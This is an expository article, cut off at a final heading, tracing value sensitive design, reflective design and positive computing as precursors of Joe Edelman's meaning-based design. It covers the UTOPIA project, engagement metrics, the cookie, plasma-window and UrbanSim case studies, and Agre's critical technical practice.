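# Value sensitive design, reflective design and positive computing as precursors of meaning-based design

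## Designing technology around what matters to people

Value sensitive design, reflective design and positive computing are approaches to designing technology that start from what matters to people. All three arose within human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Value sensitive design dates from the 1990s, reflective design from 2005 and positive computing from 2014. Meaning-based design is a later method with a similar aim. Joe Edelman, a designer who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, developed it around people's "sources of meaning", roughly the ways of living that a person regards as part of a good life and not only as a means to something else. Edelman himself calls it the Human Systems design method or Values-Based Social Design. In 2024, Edelman and two colleagues applied its central idea to artificial intelligence in a procedure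 for collecting the values that a language model should follow.

The three older approaches are precursors in the sense that they addressed the same problem earlier. There is little evidence that Edelman drew on them.

### Usability as a goal

HCI developed around computers that people used for work, and its measures suited that setting. In a typical usability test, a designer watches people attempt a task and records how many finish it, how long they take and how many mistakes they make. *Reflective Design* (Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, 2005) lists functionality, efficiency, optimality and task focus as the central values of technical practice.

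Usability is a sensible goal, but a usability test begins after somebody has chosen the task, so a good result doesn't show whether the task was worth doing. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem in *Co-operative Design* (2000). Bang & Olufsen, Danfoss and Kommunedata were the first Danish companies to set up usability laboratories, in the early 1990s, and all three later wanted to move out of the laboratory and into the field. The researchers found that designers, usability specialists and users cooperated too little. They also found that the laboratories concentrated on analysing and evaluating designs, and so had little influence over what the companies designed.

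Sengers and colleagues describe how, over about thirty years, researchers found one blind spot after another in HCI. Some argued that in trying to automate work, the field had ignored workplace politics and the complicated organisation behind apparently routine jobs. Others argued that its focus on cognition had led designers to discount emotion. By 2005 researchers were also questioning the field's focus on work itself, because methods developed for workplaces risked making the rest of life resemble work. Each omission was hard to notice at first because it was part of how the field ordinarily looked at people.

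Ease of use can even be part of the harm. A speaker in the Institute of Design's *What If Human-Centered Design Isn't Enough?* gives the example of infinite scroll, which loads more material whenever a reader nears the bottom of a page. It is an improvement by the standard of ease, because the reader doesn't have to click through to the next page, but it also removes a natural place to stop.

### Participatory design and the UTOPIA project

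One early response was participatory design, which involves a system's future users in designing it. Much of it came from Scandinavia. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, researchers and trade unions there had worked together since Kristen Nygaard's pioneering projects with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union. They shared a commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should have a say in how their workplaces run.

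The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated UTOPIA, one of the leading projects, in 1981. Graphic workstations were about to change how newspapers laid out pages and processed images, and the project aimed to develop tools that would enhance the workers' skills. Five union members joined researchers from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the University of Aarhus.

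Much of the equipment did not exist yet, so typographers could say little about what they needed from it. The team therefore made mock-ups: wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus, and sequences of colour slides that represented the steps of a job such as cropping a picture. The graphic workers carried out page make-up and image processing on these mock-ups, which let them state their requirements concretely. They also used a box of waxed cards to model and rearrange the organisation of the work. The group then wrote requirements for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and studied a pilot installation of the image-processing part in real production at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*.

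Assessing a project in which they all took part, Bødker and colleagues rate the experience and methods of UTOPIA above its pilot tool. The union members learned the advantages and drawbacks of the new technology at least as well as their employers did, and about 50,000 members of the union received the 48-page final issue of the project's newsletter. The researchers are more negative about the project's effect on the work itself. Management opposed the union's suggested changes to work, the union opposed management's suggested technology, and production stayed as it was. Production later changed in the direction the workers had wanted, with top management's support, but the researchers leave open who or what caused the change.

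UTOPIA showed that people without technical training could shape a technical specification if they had something to handle and try out. It was less suited to questioning assumptions that everyone involved shared. Sengers and colleagues point out that such cooperation between designers and users can reveal where their values clash but leave the values they share unexamined.

Bødker and colleagues observed that by 2000 information technology had spread from the workplace into all areas of life. This also created a problem of scale, because the users of a website have no union that could send five of them to a laboratory.

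### Revealed preference and engagement metrics

Companies with millions of users can learn about them from records of their behaviour instead. This practice is based on the economic idea of revealed preference, in which an observer infers what people want from what they choose, click or buy. If someone could have had A or B and took A, the observer concludes that they prefer A.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour. He warned that nothing in the paper applied to welfare economics, which studies how well off people are. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes this warning and observes that several fields still treat revealed preferences as evidence of what benefits people. One of these fields is recommender systems, the software that selects what each user of a service sees.

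An engagement metric is a total of such choices. In a draft essay from June of the same year, Edelman (2021) lists clicks, views, purchases and votes as the most common kinds. Including votes is odd, since people usually talk about engagement with software, but it shows the reasoning behind these metrics, which is that the product or policy people choose most is the one that serves them best.

Relying on people's choices has real attractions, as Edelman grants. Choices carry detailed information about how people want to live, occur in almost every part of life, and leave records that others can check. People can make them without being good at introspection. A designer who overrides people's choices based on a supposedly better idea of what they want also risks being accused of paternalism.

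Still, a choice does not always show what a person cares about. One of Edelman's examples is a person who needs a social media account to find a job. Suppose a carpenter joins a network because local builders have started to advertise work only there. She opens it every morning, scrolls for ten minutes and leaves. In the company's records she is a loyal daily user, but she cares about finding work and would close the account if the builders went back to using the telephone. She chose the network, but this does not mean that she values it, because the alternative was to miss the jobs.

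Many choices are better evidence of what a person wants than the carpenter's. Someone who chooses one library novel over another probably wants to read the one they picked. But in a count of visits, the carpenter looks the same as a neighbour who logs in for the same ten minutes each morning to read news of distant friends.

More information is lost as the figures pass through a business. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, a number of daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the financial market. Each figure may be accurate, but nobody could work out the user's wish from the revenue alone.

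### A shared question and a short timeline

The UTOPIA researchers believed a design should serve skilled work of good quality, and they found out what that required by trying mock-ups with the people who did the work. A company that relies on engagement metrics instead believes a design should serve whatever users choose, which it finds out by counting their choices.

Value sensitive design, reflective design, positive computing and meaning-based design each take a position on what a design should serve and how designers can learn about it. The two answers depend on each other. If a design should serve needs that all people share, a designer can borrow a questionnaire from psychologists. If it should serve what one particular person finds meaningful, somebody has to talk to that person or find other evidence about them.

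The main dates are these:

- 1992: Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn published a paper on human agency and responsible computer system design, which ended with a call for empirical study of people's moral psychology. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the roots of the method to it.
- 1996: Friedman's article "Value-Sensitive Design", in the magazine *Interactions*, introduced the term for an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design process.
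- 2005: Sengers and colleagues proposed reflective design, which makes critical reflection, the bringing of unconscious assumptions to awareness, a goal of design for both designers and users.
- 2014: Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters published the book *Positive Computing*, which takes psychological wellbeing as the goal.
- 2021: Edelman was teaching his method from an online textbook, *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, and in August finished the draft of *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. The course was already some months old, since Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Textbook Updates* (2021) list half a year of improvements to it.
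- 2024: Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, introduced the moral graph, a record of which values participants judge wiser than which others in a given context.

These works belong to a much larger literature. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviews thirty years of it and gives a rough measure of its growth by counting papers that mention "human values" in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. The count was 20 in 2000, 113 in 2010 and more than 210 by 2017. Scholarly publishing as a whole grew by an estimated 8 to 9 per cent a year, so the topic grew faster than publishing overall in the first decade and at roughly the same rate afterwards.

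Work on the older approaches continued after newer ones appeared. Friedman and Hendry published an updated version of their book in 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026).

### The sources that Edelman names

The order in which these approaches appeared does not show that the earlier ones influenced the later ones, but some influences are documented. Sengers and colleagues write that Friedman's method partly inspired their interest in values and that participatory design laid the foundation for their approach. Edelman traces his own work to sources in other fields.

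Edelman traces the method's metrics and surveys to the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and to be. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pioneered this approach. Edelman finds its notion of values imprecise and objects that it tends to assume all humans have the same ones. His understanding of social problems draws on sociology and political theory, above all the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor, and on research into how norms evolve. His account of agency and choice rests on the philosophers David Velleman, Ruth Chang, Isaac Levi and Elizabeth Anderson. He looks to urban planning and public health for practical ways to rebuild organisations, and names William Whyte and Esther Duflo among others.

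Edelman adds that his view of social issues owes more to sociology and political theory than to critical theories of technology or media. If anything, this remark distances him from the critical theory in which Sengers and colleagues ground reflective design.

The textbook's syllabus is consistent with the statement. The *Primary Sources Reading List* for Values-Based Data Science & Design begins with Taylor, Chang, Velleman and the psychologist James J. Gibson, whose work on perception helped Edelman treat values as policies about what to pay attention to. The second week is devoted to Sen's criticisms of revealed preference. Later weeks cover Levi on hard choices, Richard Boyd on moral realism and Robert Axelrod on the evolution of norms. Nothing on the list comes from value sensitive design, reflective design or positive computing. Nor does anything in the references of Edelman's August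 2021 draft or the 2024 paper, in which Klingefjord and colleagues credit Taylor and Chang for the philosophy of values behind their method.

Missing citations are weak evidence that Edelman was not influenced by this work, because he used to work in the field. RadicalxChange's short biography, *Joe Edelman*, describes an earlier career in HCI and programming language design, before he developed metrics for the hospitality site Couchsurfing. The *FAQ* of Human Systems, the school that taught his method, includes a question about how it differs from "other values-based design approaches", so the school knew that such approaches existed. Edelman may well have absorbed ideas from them without citing them, but his own lists of sources provide no evidence that he built on Friedman, Sengers, or Calvo and Peters.

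## Value sensitive design and the values of everyone affected

Value sensitive design adds human values to reliability, efficiency and correctness, the usual criteria for judging a design. Batya Friedman, a designer and computer scientist at the University of Washington, developed it with the psychologist Peter Kahn, the computer scientist Alan Borning and others. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) call it arguably the most widely used approach of its kind. When they searched Google Scholar for "value sensitive design" in October 2017, they found more than 3,500 works.

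The founders' case for value sensitive design begins with the limits of usability. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) borrows an example from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. In it, a hypothetical computer system looks for fraud among people applying for unemployment benefits by asking each applicant many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Applicants might find the system easy to use and still object to it as an invasion of privacy.

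Designers can't avoid such problems by leaving values out of the specification. An online calendar that shows colleagues the details of each other's appointments makes it easy to hold people to account but hard to keep anything private, whatever its designer intended. Friedman and colleagues take what they call an interactional position, which holds that a technology's features support some values and hinder others, but that the outcome also depends on its users' goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it makes a poor ladle. The founders therefore want designers to look for effects on values early and to keep looking throughout the project.

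### What the founders mean by a value

In value sensitive design, a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life. The founders' examples include friendship, morning tea, a walk in the woods and clean air. In practice, they concentrate on values that bear on ethical matters such as fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. In the 2006 paper, Friedman and colleagues list thirteen such values that often arise in the design of computer systems.

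| Value | Working definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological wellbeing |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, earn from and pass on an object or information |
| Privacy | A right to decide what information about oneself reaches other people |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone's ability to use information technology successfully |
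| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill, feel vulnerable and suffer betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways one believes will serve one's goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that a person gives knowingly and voluntarily |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing actions to the person or institution responsible |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
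| Identity | A person's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without harming ecosystems that future generations will need |

Many of the values in the table from human welfare to accountability rest on two families of moral theory, one concerned with duties and rights and the other with consequences. The remaining four are included because they are relevant to system design. The table is meant as a prompt and is acknowledged to be incomplete, with some overlapping entries. Friedman and colleagues are more cautious about such lists in their 2017 survey. A list can help a team that has never discussed values to get started, but people can also misuse it to favour the values that happen to be on it. Critics have taken this objection further.

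The founders also hold that people everywhere share certain values but act on them in different ways. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, get some privacy through conventions rather than the separate rooms found in most Western homes. Friedman and colleagues present this as an empirical claim based on psychology and anthropology, and they make it only for some values. If they are right, a designer can reasonably start with a general word such as "privacy" but still has to find out what it means to the people in question.

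### Three kinds of investigation

A project in value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and usually returns to each of them more than once.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system will affect, which values are at stake and what they mean by each. The definitions matter because people use the same word for different things. A US report on computer networks, *Trust in Cyberspace*, called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected in respects such as reliability and security. Friedman, Kahn and a colleague defined trust online as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to harm from others but believes they won't cause it. A team would test the system under the first definition but study how people judge each other's goodwill under the second.

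An empirical investigation studies the people affected by a technology. Researchers may interview, survey or observe them, or measure their heart rates, and can compare what they say with what they do. A technical investigation studies the technology itself. Researchers may examine how an existing system supports or hinders a value, or build a new system to support a value they have already identified. For example, some video systems that link offices blur the picture to protect the privacy of the person on camera, while others show a clear picture, which helps colleagues who want to know who is in and what they are doing.

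### Informed consent and web cookies

An early project on web cookies shows how the three investigations work together. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores through a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Third-party cookies come from a party other than the site the visitor opened, such as an advertiser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users about it nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

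Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They drew on sources such as the Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, and divided the idea into five parts:

- Disclosure: the user receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- Comprehension: the user interprets that information correctly.
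- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the user's decision.
- Competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- Agreement: the user has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

Disclosure and comprehension make a user informed, and the other three make the decision count as consent.

The team then carried out a technical investigation, using the five criteria to assess successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over the five years from 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for accepting or declining them. But Millett, Friedman and Felten specified six remaining problems and suggested remedies in *Cookies and web browser design* (2001).

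Some of the problems concerned disclosure. The browsers gave users some information about a cookie, but not the possible harms and benefits of accepting it. They could alert users when a site tried to store a cookie, but not when it tried to use one or for what purpose. Other problems made it hard to refuse cookies. Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies one at a time. The default setting in 1999, as in 1995, was to accept every cookie, so a beginner who left the settings alone accepted all of them without learning that there was a choice.

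Next the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape Navigator. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could notice these entries at the edge of their vision while they read a page. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie, and users could get information about it, or about cookies in general, when they needed it.

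Early versions supported informed consent but were harder to use as a result. After evaluating them during development (an empirical investigation), the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its original definition of informed consent. If a browser keeps prompting users about trivial matters, they may be numb to its prompts by the time an important one appears. If the prompts are a nuisance, users will accept or decline everything by rote, as can happen with cookie banners.

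The cookie project is good evidence that designers can break a moral idea into parts, assess existing software against it and use it to guide new software. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) write in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that early projects aimed to show this was possible, at a time when many people claimed it was not. Building a new sidebar that works does not establish whether its users made choices they were happier with.

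### Stakeholders and value tensions

The cookie project focused on the person using the browser, but most systems also affect people who never use them. Friedman and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else the system affects. Their usual example is computerised medical records. Designers of these systems have often considered the doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurance companies that use the records, but given too little attention to the privacy of the patients the records describe.

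In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to start a stakeholder analysis by naming as many indirect groups as they can. Designers then give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups that it affects to some extent. They need a rule like this because almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder in something. They should be able to justify the groups they leave out as well as those they include. For each remaining group, they write down the likely benefits and harms and match these to values. An invasion of privacy is easy to match, but a robot's companionship is harder because it may involve psychological welfare, accountability and identity.

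Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, so one person can be both. An urban planner who uses a simulation of the city she lives in is a direct stakeholder at work, and an indirect one when the resulting transport plan affects her street. The categories also don't indicate how much power a person has, since an assembly line worker may use a system all day and have no control over it.

This process usually reveals value tensions, in which a design decision affects values that conflict, either within one person or between groups. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a tension as a constraint on the range of possible designs rather than choose one value over another. One research team used this approach at a large software company that wanted a shared store of code and knowledge. Employees cared about their privacy and reputation, but also about knowing about each other's work.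 Software alone could not have resolved this tension, because managers decided what a contribution was worth. The team designed both technical features, such as anonymous posts, and management policies on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

Some tensions stay unresolved. The possible outcomes in the University of Washington's teaching cases on UW Pressbooks include dialogue in which people accept a tension as it stands.

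### The plasma-display window

Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues studied the direct and indirect stakeholders of a single installation. Many people work in offices without windows, and earlier research suggested that they would benefit from a view of nature. In a 1984 study by Roger Ulrich, surgical patients recovered better in rooms that overlooked trees than in rooms that faced a brick wall. The team wanted to know whether a live picture of the outdoors would have similar benefits. They put a high-definition camera on top of a university building, overlooking a plaza with a fountain. In an office about 15 feet below the camera, they covered the window with a 50-inch plasma screen that showed almost exactly the same view.

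Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, in *A plasma display window?* (2008), report an experiment with 90 participants. Thirty had the real window, 30 had the plasma screen, and 30 had a blank wall, which the researchers made by drawing light-blocking curtains. During a two-hour session, the researchers measured how quickly participants' heart rates recovered from mild stress, recorded where they looked second by second, and gave them cognitive and creative tasks.

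In the preliminary results, participants looked at the screen just as often as at the real window, and more often than at the blank wall. But Popular Science's *Is digital nature as soothing as the real deal* reports that participants recovered from stress best with the real window, and that the screen was no better than the wall. People who spent longer looking out of the real window recovered more, but spending longer looking at the screen made no difference.

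The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives two possible explanations. One is that the screen had technical limits. It was flat and made up of pixels, and the view did not shift properly as the viewer moved. The other, which the researchers thought more likely, is that participants knew the view was less real. Comparing the screen with the window can't separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the screen's flaws also knew it was a screen.

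Meanwhile the camera was filming everybody who crossed the plaza. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 750 of these passers-by. The researchers told them about the camera and asked whether it would be all right to show the live picture in each of seven places. The table gives the percentage who answered "not all right".

| Where the live picture appears | Men | Women | All |
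|---|---|---|---|
| An office in the building with an outside window | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| An office in the building without a window | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| One apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 47 |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 46 |
| Thousands of homes in the local area | 32 | 52 | 42 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 44 |
| Millions of homes across the globe | 33 | 54 | 43 |

Only 22 per cent said that the existing display violated their privacy. Of those 165 people, 72 per cent thought there should be a law to restrict such displays, and 36 per cent said that their privacy would be violated even if a big sign announced the camera. But only 45 per cent accepted all seven uses, which leaves 55 per cent with some concern, the figure given in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006). The 22 and 55 per cent figures are both correct, but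 a reader who saw only one of them would get quite a different impression of public opinion.

The researchers had expected people to mind more as the audience grew, but slightly more people objected to an audience in a single nearby apartment than to one in millions of homes. One interviewee's reasoning helps explain this. They found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one down the road, because the viewer in Tokyo couldn't come to the plaza.

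The team also interviewed 120 people, 30 in the plaza and 90 in the office. In the office, 30 sat in front of the working screen and 60 had to imagine it. Half of each group were women. None of the 15 men at the screen objected to showing the picture in an office or a single apartment, and at most one objected to each larger audience. Among the 15 men in the plaza, between 13 and 40 per cent objected, depending on the use. Men who only imagined the screen answered much like the men in the plaza. Women's answers differed little between the groups, and women at the screen objected more often than the men there.

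These results strongly support asking indirect stakeholders themselves. If the team had interviewed only men using the screen, they would have found almost no objection. The results also suggest that people who imagine a product may judge it differently from people who are already enjoying it. However, the groups were small, and nine in ten interviewees were between 18 and 25. A follow-up study in Stockholm found a similar pattern, according to the University of Washington.

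The interviews also show why it helps to define a value before asking about it. Some participants who disliked the camera worried about physical safety or embarrassment rather than privacy, and others minded mainly that nobody had told them about it. A sign might have satisfied the last group, but it would not have helped someone afraid of a stalker.

In 2017 Friedman and colleagues still described the installation as a tension between possible physiological benefits for office workers and the privacy and security of people outside. The stress results give little support for those benefits. The screen may have had benefits that a heart-rate monitor doesn't detect, but by this measure the passers-by gave up some privacy with no benefit to the office workers.

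### UrbanSim and conflicting values

UrbanSim had to serve people who disagreed about many values, whereas the cookie and plasma projects each dealt with only a handful. It is a computer simulation that predicts how an urban area will develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as a new rail line or an urban growth boundary. Paul Waddell, Borning and their colleagues developed it for planners, officials and citizens. Some wanted walkable neighbourhoods and open space, while others cared more about property rights, cheap housing or room for businesses to expand.

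The team separated the values that the software would explicitly support from those that its stakeholders happened to hold. They committed to supporting fairness (in particular freedom from bias), accountability and democracy. To support democracy, they decided that the model should not favour or rule out any stakeholder's values in advance. Users choose from a large collection of measurable results, called indicators. For example, people who care about the countryside can compare policies by the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year, and people who care about traffic can compare them by the shares of travel by car and public transport.

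This decision affected the code. Some stakeholders cared a lot about walking, which needs a finer spatial scale to simulate than car traffic does. The team also kept the component models as separate as possible and stored results in a database, so that they could add indicators quickly as new concerns came up. To be accountable, they published the source code, bug reports and plans. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red whenever the software failed a test.

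The researchers gave the model data from 1980 for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it forward to 1994 and compared the result with what had actually happened. The correlation between predicted and actual employment was 0.917 when they allowed for a radius of one grid cell, or 150 metres. That is a good result for a forecast of where jobs will be, but it doesn't measure whether the software made planning fairer or more democratic. Friedman and colleagues accept that UrbanSim can't ensure democratic decisions by itself.

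### Methods for finding out what people value

UrbanSim's designers personally favoured protecting the environment, although the project had promised to treat environmental values and others, such as economic development, even-handedly. They dealt with this through value source analysis, in which a team lists separately the values that the project supports, those that the designers hold personally and those of each stakeholder group. The team then plans how to handle any differences between the lists. The UrbanSim team scheduled regular design reviews to make sure that the project's stated values received proper attention.

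Value source analysis is one of fourteen methods in the 2017 survey. The projects above also used stakeholder analysis, the model of informed consent, and the joint design of technology and social rules. For the plaza interviews, the researchers wrote a 36-page coding manual, which defines categories for sorting people's answers. The seven questions about offices, apartments and Tokyo are an example of what the founders call scalable information dimensions, where an interviewer varies something such as distance or the number of viewers to find the point at which people's judgements change. Other methods use sketches, mock-ups and prototypes, long-term fieldwork in a community, prompts for people who are designing something together, and a deck of 32 "Envisioning Cards". The remaining three methods are value scenarios, interviews, and "value dams and flows".

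A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Ordinary design scenarios tend to follow one user through one task, whereas value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders, widespread use and longer-term effects. Czeskis and colleagues wrote about twenty of them while planning a study of phone software for parents and teenagers. In one, a widowed father trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben, but a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't monitor their child's phone is negligent, and he eventually installs a tracking program in secret. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns things about Ben's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. Then Ben catches him looking, and their relationship never quite recovers. Although no user complains of a fault in the program, the story raises concerns about trust, the privacy of a boy who never had the software on his phone,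 and the pressure on other parents once monitoring becomes normal.

Stakeholders can also write scenarios. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, service providers and police officers to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wanted to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to your ear while hitchhiking, even one that doesn't work, puts off dangerous drivers. Another man doubted that phones kept people safe, because someone who called the police about a crime might get beaten up for it later. A designer who began with a list of phone features would probably have missed these uses and concerns.

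Friedman and colleagues recommend that interviewers ask "Why?" more than once. In their example, an older person dislikes a home video system. Asked why, the person says they are happy for their family to know that they have visitors, but not who the visitors are. Asked again, the person says they might have a new friend who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a value tension, and the second explains what privacy means to this person.

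The founders also advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is trust?", because people hold many concepts that they can't easily describe. It usually works better to ask about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. The interviewer needs a working definition beforehand to know which situations to ask about. This is one of the main ways conceptual work shapes what an empirical study can find, and if the definition leaves something out, the questions may leave it out too.

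Value dams and flows is a method for narrowing the options once stakeholders have given their views. Designers first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam), then favour the remaining options that a good percentage find appealing (a flow). Denning and colleagues used this method with patients who had implanted heart devices, which need protection against unauthorised access. They showed the patients rough mock-ups of possible solutions, including a bracelet printed with a password and a password tattooed in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, then eliminated the approaches that patients found objectionable.

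A majority vote could have imposed such a tattoo on people who hated the idea, so the method protects a minority. The cut-off is harder to defend. Researchers have used about 7 to 10 per cent, but Friedman and colleagues say that how to choose a suitable threshold is still an open question.

### Open problems and the 2026 edition

In 2016, 41 researchers met in Leiden to identify the main problems facing value sensitive design. In the resulting report, published in 2021, Friedman and colleagues wrote that, with a few exceptions, projects had not addressed power directly. Many had assumed that the researchers' own practices, company policies or the law would support doing the right thing. Friedman and colleagues also called for better evaluation, including a collection of case studies that covers failures as well as successes. A project can fail because the method is poor or because somebody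 applied it badly, and studying only successes gives little help in telling which.

About 40 per cent of the 2026 edition of Friedman and Hendry's book is new, according to the Value Sensitive Design Lab, the founders' research group. It explains twenty-two methods, up from seventeen in the first edition of 2019, and covers thirteen areas of application, up from ten. The added areas are bias in computing, materials and imagination, and technology policy.

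One of the five new methods is the data statement, which documents a language dataset. Another is Diverse Voices, which Friedman and Lassana Magassa have used to improve Washington State's principles on technology and access to justice. Security Cards combine value sensitive design with security threat analysis. The other two are a values hierarchy and Metaphor Cards. The publisher's description on Adlibris (2026) also mentions new theory and a new explanation of the three investigations, using healthcare robots as the example.

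Much of the new material is for teaching and practice, including eight hands-on "studios" for classrooms and professional training. In a podcast that the Tech Policy Lab summarised in September 2026, Friedman said engineers often protest that they are not moral philosophers and don't have much time. She and Hendry wanted a toolkit that engineers could use quickly and confidently to make better, if not perfect, systems. Hendry advises teams that feel paralysed to write working definitions of the values involved. According to the 2017 survey, a few sentences for each value should be enough.

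## Reflective design and unexamined assumptions

Value sensitive design depends on someone being able to name the value at stake. Reflective design deals with assumptions so familiar that designers and users share them without noticing. Suppose a museum asks its visitors how to improve its handheld guide. They will probably ask for clearer text or more paintings, because they assume that a guide passes information from experts to novices. The curators and designers assume the same, so nobody has a reason to question it. Sengers and colleagues concluded that asking users is not enough, and that critical reflection should be one of a design's outcomes.

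In reflective design, critical reflection is more demanding than looking back over a week's step counts. It should make people aware of their assumptions and let them choose whether to keep them. Without it, people adopt attitudes, habits and even identities that they might reject if they thought about them. Critical reflection also affects how people experience ordinary things. For example, shopping for meat feels different to someone who has become aware of factory farming.

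### Roots in critical theory

The idea comes from critical theory, a group of traditions that includes Marxism, feminism, the study of race, media studies and psychoanalysis. Sengers and colleagues trace it to Enlightenment philosophers, who held that people should use their own reason to understand the world instead of accepting what the Church or other authorities taught. But later thinkers pointed out that people reason from assumptions they have absorbed from their culture, and that these affect what they notice before they begin to reason. Someone can therefore think carefully about a situation and still miss how gender, race or economics has shaped their view of it.

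This applies to designers as much as to users, as HCI's earlier neglect of emotion and workplace politics showed. In a workshop paper, *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design*, the same four researchers proposed a method for finding such blind spots (Boehner, David and colleagues, 2005). They took the method from artificial intelligence and offered it as a complement to existing approaches based on ethics, including value sensitive design.

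### Critical technical practice and planning in AI

Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed critical technical practice to help a technical field that keeps running into the same problems. It has four moves:

1. Identify the field's core metaphors.
2. Notice what those metaphors leave at the margins.
3. Invert the metaphors to bring what was marginal to the centre.
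4. Build a technology that embodies the alternative.

Agre's main example was planning. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalls that until the mid-1980s AI researchers took it for granted that activity results from making plans and carrying them out. Usually, one program (the planner) worked out a sequence of steps and a simpler one (the executive) performed them.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, raise four objections to treating plans as programs in this way. Constructing such plans can take an unmanageable amount of computation. Unpredictable events, such as the actions of other people, disrupt them. An executive that can't reason about what to do needs impractically detailed instructions. Something also has to connect the symbols in the plan to objects in the world, which can take a lot of work when the object is one suitcase among many at an airport. Agre and Chapman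 suspect that the word "execution" helped hide these problems, because it suggests following a plan exactly.

This view treated improvisation as marginal. To show how much people improvise, Agre gave three people who didn't know the area a short set of directions from his flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. All three found their way, although the directions did not mention that Essex Street had no sign where they had to cross it, or that they would need to go around a fence. The three people used the directions as one resource among others and worked out the rest as they went.

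Agre and Chapman then built the alternative, a program called Pengi that plays the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin, which kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Suppose no cube is in line with a bee, but the penguin could kick one so that it stops against another cube and ends up in line. A planning program might write a plan with four steps: go to the side of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube and kick it again. Pengi instead looks for arrangements on the screen that suggest a useful move, makes the move and looks again. It may well take the same four steps, but it makes the last kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, not because the kick is the next step in a plan.

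Pengi was only partly finished. It played a decent game but did silly things in situations its designers had not prepared it for, and they accepted that a harder game might sometimes require a plan. The program is therefore good evidence that some organised, goal-directed activity needs no plan, but much weaker evidence about how people act in general, since most of life is slower and more complicated than Pengo.

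AI researchers welcomed the Pengi program more than the criticism behind it. *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, which Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers wrote ten years after the paper on reflective design, describes how the 1987 paper on Pengi started a new area of AI research. Agre had also wanted researchers to rethink their picture of human activity, and was frustrated when they adopted the technical work but otherwise changed little. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, returns to this neglected part of the project, in which Agre treated AI as a mathematical form of philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different.

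Sengers and colleagues changed critical technical practice in three ways. Agre meant it mainly for designers, and they extended it to users. He turned to it when technical work was stuck, but they recommend it at any stage, because every design puts some things at the centre and others at the margins. He also saw criticism as a means to technical progress, while they give critical and technical questions equal importance. The last two changes make success harder to judge. Agre could check whether the program Pengi played the game, but a museum guide that already delivers information reasonably well has no technical fault for a new design to fix.

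### Critical design, ludic design and surprise

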